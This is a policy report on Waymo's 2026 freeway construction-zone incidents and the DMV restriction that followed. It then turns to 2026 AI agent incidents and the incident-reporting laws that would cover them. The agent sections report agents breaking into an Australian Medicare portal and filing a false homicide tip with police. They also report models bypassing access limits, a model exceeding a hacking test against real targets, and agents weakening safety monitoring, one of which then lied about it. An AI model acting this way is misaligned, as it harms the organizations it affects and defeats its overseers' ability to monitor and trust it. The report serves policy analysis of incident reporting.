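The April rules let the DMV tailor a restriction to a specific problem. According to the California DMV announcement of the rules, it can limit a company's fleet, the speed of its cars, and the areas, road types, hours and weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car. If one company's cars kept handling wet roads badly, for instance, the DMV could bar them from driving in the rain without restricting the rest of the service.

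Some legal grounds for a restriction do not depend on how well the cars drive. The DMV can restrict a company that ignores a request for information about an incident, or one whose vehicles the US Department of Transportation has ordered out of service. To restrict a company for dangerous driving, the DMV must find an unreasonable risk, or an imminent hazard if it wants to act without 30 days' notice.

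The California DMV expects to do much of its work after a company has a permit. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why it dropped a plan to make companies with heavy driverless trucks submit every route they would use. Commenters had called the plan burdensome. The DMV decided it could rely partly on regular data reports and on its new power to ask about specific incidents, an approach that works only if it hears about those incidents.

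### Pony.ai and the older power

The DMV rarely used its older power to suspend or revoke permits. When it let Pony.ai drive again in late 2022, about a year after the company's crash, it required a safety driver. That condition was in effect a restriction, but the DMV imposed it only after taking away the permit altogether.

The DMV then suspended Pony.ai a second time, apparently because of violations involving its test drivers, and reinstated it at the end of the year. The company later moved its operations out of California and, according to the California State Assembly paper, now operates in China.

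### From Phoenix to the June recall

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California without paying passengers, according to Paoletto. The first known trouble with construction zones came in April 2026. Most of the details are in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote.

On April 11, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them beforehand. Its Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures.

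On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," passenger Elliot Slade said in The Washington Times (2026). *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger's video on X that showed a car speeding through cones and past police. Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company understood the causes.

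Waymo gave two causes. The ADS sometimes didn't recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. For example, if a truck cuts in just as the open lanes narrow, an ADS that ranks avoiding the truck above staying out of a closed lane may steer through a gap in the cones, even if it has detected them. The school bus fault was similar because the ADS ranked getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped.

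The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, all of those able to drive on freeways without a person. Sources give four dates for it:

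- June 8, when Waymo's safety board decided on a recall;
- June 12, the date of Waymo's report in NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026);
- June 13, when NHTSA received the report, according to a copy of its database entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026);
- June 17, the submission date on NHTSA's first public version of the recall report.

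The most likely explanation is that Waymo sent the report on Friday, June 12, and NHTSA logged it the next day and published it on Wednesday, June 17. The sending date matters because a manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA after deciding that a defect exists. A report sent on June 12 met that deadline, but one sent on June 17 would have been two days late.

The dates given for Waymo's return to the freeways also conflict. In the July 2 version of its report, Waymo wrote that it began updating the software on June 16, began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. Barmann puts the return to California and Arizona freeways in late July and early August. Both accounts could be right if Waymo first resumed freeway driving without public passengers, or in only a few places.

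Waymo imposed both pauses on itself and, as far as the public record shows, also decided when the cars were ready to return. There is no sign that the DMV used its new powers in May, although it had adopted them three weeks before the Bay Area incidents.

### Eleven more closed lanes and a traffic break

Waymo's cars were soon entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9, using figures from a later recall.

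There is little evidence in these counts that the June fix did much. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The comparison is rough because the spring filing also referred to unspecified "other events", and Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. No incidents are publicly known from the summer, which may mean that the fix worked well then, or only that the later count starts in October.

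The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on November 9. If one Waymo misreads a closure, the next one to reach it may well do the same, because it runs the same software. A quick warning to the rest of the fleet should prevent most of these repeats. Waymo's June changes were partly meant to help the company respond when a car entered a construction zone, but three cars still got into the closure on November 9.

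That closure was on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5 and the next incident, on Interstate 280, to November 6. November 9 and 10 are more likely, because those dates match the three cars in the recall figures and because the DMV's spokesman told KQED that both incidents had happened the previous week (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, November 17, 2026).

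The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and drivers have to stay behind them so that crews can clear debris or a crash from the empty road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to pass in the fast lane. When an officer swerved in front of it, the car tried to go around and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder.

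The highway patrol held this car back. If it had got through, it would have driven at freeway speed towards people who believed the road was empty. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding obstacles that it probably wouldn't have hurt anyone, but that even a small chance of it doing so is unacceptable.

### The restriction of November 11

The DMV acted about two days after the Burlingame incident. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It also cited the traffic break and noted that the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May 18 incidents.

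The finding allowed the DMV to skip the 30 days' notice. Skipping it was justified, because at the October and November rate there would have been roughly eight more entries into construction zones in another month. The lack of collisions counts in Waymo's favour, but the DMV's test is whether there is danger, and workers behind cones depend on drivers staying out of the closed area.

MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. If it had applied only to the deployment permit, Waymo could have kept sending empty cars onto the freeways as tests. Waymo can still test there with a trained specialist in the car.

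The DMV could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as a ban on freeway driving at night or in areas with planned roadworks, but that would not have addressed traffic breaks, which happen at any hour and don't appear on a schedule of closures. Under the old rules, the DMV could only have asked Waymo to pause or stopped the company's whole driverless service in California.

The main difference from Waymo's own pause in May is that the DMV decides when the restriction ends. It stays in place until Waymo shows the agency that it has taken effective corrective action.

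### Why the public heard six days late

The restriction took effect on November 11, Veterans Day, and the DMV disclosed it by email on Tuesday, November 17. The DMV has not publicly explained the six-day delay. Waymo didn't announce the restriction earlier either.

A partial restriction is easier to miss than a suspension. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it announced the decision the same day, and people would have noticed anyway that the cars were gone. Waymo's cars were still all over San Francisco and Los Angeles after November 11, so a passenger whose ride took a slower route had no particular reason to suspect a state order.

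The delay probably did little harm in California, because the cars were already off the freeways there, but it may have mattered more in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 17, the day the California restriction became public, the company announced that it had paused those rides too. If the pause started only then, Waymo drove on other states' freeways for six days after California had judged the same kind of driving an imminent hazard. The DMV could avoid this by publishing every restriction on the day it takes effect.

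### Who noticed the incidents

| Date in 2026 | Incident | How the public learned of it | First known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo's recall report in June | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | A passenger's video | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo's recall report in November | None known before November 11 |
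| November 9 | Three cars entered a closure on US 101 | The DMV's statement of November 17 | DMV restriction |
| November 10 | One car tried to pass a traffic break on I-280 | Another driver's video | DMV restriction |

Waymo evidently has good information about its own cars, since its committee met within a day of both the April 19 and May 18 incidents. People outside the company relied mostly on videos. The eight incidents in October and early November seem not to have been reported publicly until Waymo filed its recall, after the DMV had already acted. It isn't known whether Waymo had told the DMV about them, or who alerted the agency to the Burlingame closure.

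None of these incidents required a federal crash report, because the cars hit nothing. California's new data reports would probably have omitted them too. A car that keeps moving doesn't count as immobilized, and companies have to report hard braking only during testing, so a commercial robotaxi can drive through a construction site without triggering a routine incident report to either agency.

Notices of noncompliance played no visible part either. The company would have had 24 hours to forward even a priority notice about the traffic break, so the DMV might have acted before receiving it.

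### The two recalls of November

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles running either the fifth- or sixth-generation system, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

The first recall is for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a defect very close to the one Waymo said it had fixed in June. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and had no software remedy when it filed, so for now it is keeping the cars off freeways. Rivers notes that Waymo took the same approach to a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year.

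The second recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the car then failed to stay stopped. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

Any fix must specify how long a car should follow a signal it can no longer detect. Suppose an officer holds up a hand to stop a car, and a bus then passes between them. If the car stops following the signal, it may pull out into traffic that the officer is waving through. If it waits indefinitely, it may block the junction after the officer has left. A human driver would usually wait for the bus to pass and look again.

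The collision may be one that Waymo reported to NHTSA in May. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the report, which describes a crash at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove in. It was travelling at 8 miles an hour when it collided with a car that an officer had directed into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but Waymo had to report the crash within five days because both cars needed towing.

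The circumstances fit the recall, though neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have confirmed the connection. If it is the same crash, the fix took more than five months to reach every car. The narrative also doesn't mention the most important fact about the defect, which is whether an officer had signalled the Waymo to stop or the car had lost sight of one. A reader of the federal database could easily take the crash for an ordinary misunderstanding at a busy junction.

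### Waymo's position and the conditions for a return

Waymo says it is working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. According to Potter, the company stressed that the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also cites its overall record, including 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The description is hard to reconcile with 11 entries into closed lanes in under six weeks, after a recall meant to prevent them. The safety record is more relevant, since some passengers will switch to human-driven cars. But Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how often its cars encounter a closed lane and how often they enter one, along with an estimate for human drivers, who also stray into closed lanes.

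Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not publicly said how much proof would be enough. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no entries. Tests with a specialist on board can supply some of these, provided Waymo counts it as a failure whenever the specialist has to take over. Simulations could add many more, but they would be less convincing for improvised events such as traffic breaks.

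The DMV has given no timetable. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the software for closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off freeways across the country.

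## AI agent incidents of 2026 and the reporting laws that apply to them

Other drivers could see and film Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, but when an AI agent misuses a website, often only the company running the agent has a clear record of who did it. In two cases from the summer of 2026, public bodies learned what an agent had done to their systems about 12 weeks later, and only because the company told them.

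In both cases, the company that built the model was also running the agent, so it was both developer and deployer, and there was no customer to share the blame.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public products. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the agent's task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. After failing to find the figures in public data, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on June 19 and retrieved both public and non-public files.

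OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach when it happened. The company went back through old training runs after its agents breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

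OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email said an OpenAI model had found and used a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

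The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. But OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent through the same channel that a member of the public would use to report a weak password. A phone call to the agency's security chief would probably have saved several days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at a press conference in New York, as Coker (2026) reported on September 24 in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it should have handled its response better.

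OpenAI also named three other agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June. It had notified Victoria's health department on September 10, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on September 18, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on September 24, when the Medicare breach was already in the news. The material the agents downloaded from the institute appears to have been public. OpenAI said the agents had not taken records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

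Accounts of the Medicare breach differ on whether the model obtained login credentials. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took them along with internal files. OpenAI may have learned more after it sent the email, or the article may have confused this breach with the case at the crime statistics bureau, where a model did use exposed credentials. The difference matters because the agency would have to replace any stolen passwords immediately.

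On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. The government started its own taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027. There is no sign that OpenAI has been fined.

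### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Writing as a member of the public, it falsely claimed that it might have information and remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched a description.

Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on random webpages and carry them out. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. A person given the same instructions would have known not to send police a made-up sighting, but the model had no specific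 rule against it.

The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide detectives. That was lucky, because a false sighting could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7, and published its report on October 9. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the October 7 date. After Anthropic told them, officers found the tip in the site's records, where it had been for 81 days. They had no earlier reason to look for it, and nothing in the reported text identified its author as an AI model.

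The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that department officials also met Anthropic representatives. There is no public sign of a penalty in this case either.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | June 19, 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
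| The company found out | By August 12 | September 28 |
| The company told the affected body | September 10 | October 7 |
| The public learned of it | By September 24, from the prime minister | October 9, from Anthropic and the police |
| Time from act to discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |

In both cases, the company took longer to detect the incident than to decide what to do about it. Detection took up about two-thirds of the delay in Australia and nearly nine-tenths in Philadelphia. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the time after detection.

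OpenAI has less of an excuse for its part of the delay. It knew by mid-August that its agent had broken into a government server through a weakness that others could also have found, but the agency went four more weeks without a warning to fix it. Anthropic waited nine days over a tip that had little urgency by then, though that is still a long time to check one form.

### What the companies disclosed voluntarily

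Both companies published much more than these two cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October 9 report, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
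- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training in response. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing had blocked the model.

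Anthropic also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). Anthropic can decide when to restore access, as Waymo could with its own freeway pause in May.

Anthropic published a second report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23. It covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had published its own account on August 4, so an outside body found the problem and made it public more than two months before the developer's detailed assessment.

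This is also one of the few agent incidents with a measure of exposure, in this case the total number of runs. The rate was very high, at 9 of 43 runs (21%), but the model had its cyber safeguards switched off, had internet access and was given a hacking task. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent misbehaves.

OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and had published 19 by October 16, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June. On October 20, it described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

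These reports contain details that no regulator had forced the companies to publish, some of them embarrassing. But each company chose which cases to describe, when to publish them and how serious to call them. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, the public can't ask most of the organizations whether they agree that the impact was minimal. Philadelphia's police department, which did comment publicly, said the city took the incident very seriously.

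Voluntary disclosure also depends on how thoroughly a company searches its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a task) and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems, which it disclosed on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. In them it found a fourth case, from January.

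Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. Few companies have published anything comparable, but Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip almost three weeks after it disclosed these results on September 9. The search may have ranked the tip as less severe, or may not have covered it at all.

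In September, the heads of Anthropic and other leading AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump under which the companies would police themselves. Hutchinson reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it.

### What four laws require

Three US states and the European Union impose most of the binding duties to report AI incidents. The state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, while Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes.

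California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the only one of the three state laws in effect during the summer. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
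- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

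New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred. If the state applies the act that way, a company could investigate for weeks before the 72 hours began. NHTSA ruled out this delay for vehicle crashes by counting unverified information as notice.

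Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its deadline for reporting incidents, who receives the reports, and the penalties should be checked in the enacted text.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. This requirement was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for most uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

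| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Probably similar to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental rights law |
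| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Not confirmed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Not confirmed | Market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
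| Publicity | Reports are exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | Not confirmed | No general duty to publish |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Not confirmed | Set by member states; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of related duties |

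California and New York define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are both well above that threshold. A smaller frontier developer in California has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to.

### Whether the laws would cover the Medicare breach

SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was injured and the breach of a statistics portal caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The model was probably large enough for the law to cover, and the law doesn't exempt internal use. California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

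The agent's conduct in the Medicare breach looks very much like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one kind of conduct that can make up a catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't require a report until the harm is enormous or there is a death or injury. A robotaxi crash, by contrast, can be reportable if the repair bill is just over $1,000.

Suppose an agent wiped a hospital's appointment system, and the hospital spent $20 million restoring it. The developer wouldn't have to report this in California if no patient was injured. If a patient died because of the resulting delay, the developer would have 15 days to report it, but only if the event counted as a loss of control, a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. A company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could have switched off at any moment, even though nobody was watching it.

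The last trigger, deception of the developer, doesn't require anyone to get hurt. In the Medicare case, the agent got around Services Australia's controls rather than OpenAI's, and OpenAI hasn't described any attempt by the agent to hide this from the company. If OpenAI found such an attempt in its logs, the trigger would apply only if the attempt also revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

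The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it is a much better candidate. It apparently did this outside any test designed to provoke such behavior. It is unclear from the public account whether the agent used deception to get around the monitoring or only lied afterwards. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the case showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it didn't. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential.

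New York's amended law would probably have given the same answers if it had been in force, and so would Illinois's if its definition matches. The earlier version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have given different ones. It covered cases in which a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model that broke into a government server while looking up medicine spending arguably fit that description. OpenAI could have replied that breaching a statistics portal is weak evidence of such a risk, but it would have had to consider whether the breach qualified.

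Article 73 would not have applied even if its postponed rules had been in force. Researching public spending isn't a high-risk use, and the breach happened in Australia, where there is no EU authority to receive a report.

Article 55 of the AI Act is more relevant. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. It is unclear whether these rules cover an internal model that OpenAI had not put on the European market, because the act generally excludes research and testing before release. It is also unclear whether a breach without serious harm would qualify.

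### Whether the laws would cover the Philadelphia tip

The false tip is further from every reporting threshold. It caused no injury or measurable damage. The model deceived, or tried to deceive, the police, but the state laws' deception trigger covers only deception of the developer, and Anthropic has not described any.

SB 53's reporting requirement may not apply to the model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller, cheaper models, and the company does not appear to have published how much computing power it used to train this one. If the total was below 10^26 operations, the law would only encourage a report, even for an incident that caused deaths. Yet an agent running on a small model can submit a false police report as easily as one running on a large model.

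The EU's AI Act treats some police uses of AI as high-risk, such as systems that assess the reliability of evidence, but those rules apply to AI used by or for the police. In this incident, the police only received a tip. If detectives in an EU country had acted on it and arrested the wrong person, that might have breached fundamental rights, but Article 73 would still have applied only if the AI system was high-risk.

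### What the deadlines would have changed

If these laws had covered both incidents, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to New York by August 15 and to California by August 27, counting from August 12, by which time it had documented the breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, so it would have missed both deadlines if it had told regulators no sooner. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. A report to regulators that same day would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days.

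The four laws also contain no general duty to tell the organization whose system an agent misused. California's 24-hour notice could reach an affected police force or safety agency, but only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A timely report on the Medicare breach would have gone to emergency officials in California, who could have kept it confidential while Services Australia continued to run a portal with a security flaw.

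## Which parts of vehicle reporting would work for AI agents

A rule for AI agents could copy much from the rules for driverless cars. Provisions that govern a company's conduct, such as deadlines and penalties for false reports, would need fairly small changes. The rule would also need substitutes for provisions that rely on a car being visible on a public road, and some of those substitutes are weak.

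### A trigger that doesn't wait for harm

Reporting under the federal crash order starts with a physical impact, which is usually easy to recognize. Online harm often involves no such obvious event. If an agent copies a company's customer list, the company may not notice until somebody misuses the list months later.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a crash is an act that a computer records at the time. An agent might enter an account without permission, retrieve non-public files, delete data, move money or send false information to a public body. A rule could require a report of any of these acts, whether or not anyone was harmed. This would avoid the gap in the crash order that kept Waymo's school bus violations out of the federal data.

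Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared definitions of an AI incident and found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act require harm that has actually happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. Leaving out incidents that caused no harm can greatly reduce how much a regulator learns. Wei and Heim (2026), who studied reporting in nine US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

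A trigger based on recorded acts can miss harm when the agent had permission to act. The Philadelphia police form invited anyone to send a tip, so the agent did nothing unauthorized by opening it. The trigger can also miss harm spread across many acts that are each too small to matter, as when 50,000 agents each post one misleading product review. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. A regulator could ask for a report on each affected organization, with a shared reference number for the fault, so that it could count both the organizations and the faults.

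Companies will also look for exceptions. Many state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and Kesari (2023), discussed by Wei and Heim, found that companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. If a rule for AI agents exempted "public" data, companies could similarly try to use that exemption for files they had left exposed by mistake.

### A clock that starts before the company is sure

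Under the crash order, unverified information from any source counts as notice. For an agent, that could be a complaint from a website's owner, a news story or an alert from the company's own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies would therefore need a complaints address that somebody checks every day.

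It is harder to decide when an automated alert should start the reporting clock. When Anthropic searched its transcripts in 2026, the first automated stage flagged 9.2 million of them. If every flag counted as notice, the company would face 9.2 million reporting deadlines, nearly all for transcripts with no incident. But if the clock started only when the company confirmed an incident, it could delay reporting by delaying confirmation. A compromise would give the company seven days to review an alert. The clock would start when a reviewer judged that an incident had probably happened, or when the seven days ran out.

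Even this deadline would not speed up detection, and slow detection was the main cause of delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. An agent rule therefore also needs a duty to search for incidents. NHTSA declined to impose that duty on carmakers, but the case for it is stronger with agents because a company that runs an agent can usually keep a full text record of what the agent did. Ford, by contrast, had not set up its cars to send crash information back to the company.

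### When the developer and deployer each see half

NHTSA names the companies that must report, and a robotaxi company usually has both the car's data and the people who can interpret it. With an agent, the information is often split between companies. Suppose a travel agency's agent, built on another company's model, cancels the wrong customers' bookings. Explaining the event requires information from both companies. The agency sees the cancellations and knows what permissions it gave the agent, while the developer knows which version of the model was running and whether other customers have had the same trouble.

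The simplest solution is to make the developer and the deployer both responsible for reporting, and to accept a single report that combines what they know. The deployer would normally file it, since it is more likely to hear from the people affected, and the developer would have to supply technical details within a few days. NHTSA has a similar arrangement for vehicles with several responsible companies. A regulator could list the largest developers and hosting companies by name, but it couldn't list every business that uses an agent, so it would need a general definition of deployers.

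This fails when there is no company to name. Anyone with a good enough computer can download a model and run an agent privately. Abraham and colleagues found the same contrast between driverless cars and deepfakes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its autonomous driving, and regulators knew which company to contact. Deepfake software had already spread among anonymous users, and no agency could recall it. In their analysis, deepfake risk fell significantly after an early policy by the video platform TikTok, but not after later government frameworks. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that rules for privately run agents should focus on the services those agents have to use.

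### A licence plate for agents

A passer-by who sees a robotaxi run a red light can note the licence plate, and the state can trace the owner. A website operator who sees an AI agent misbehave has less identifying information, because internet addresses change, several users can share one, and a login token identifies an agent on only one service.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose two remedies. Identity binding would tie an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as vehicle registries do for cars. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent and could link to information such as which tools it can use. If the agent split its task among sub-agents, the ID could connect their actions to the original agent. The user's name wouldn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a good legal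 reason, much as internet providers give customer information to criminal investigators.

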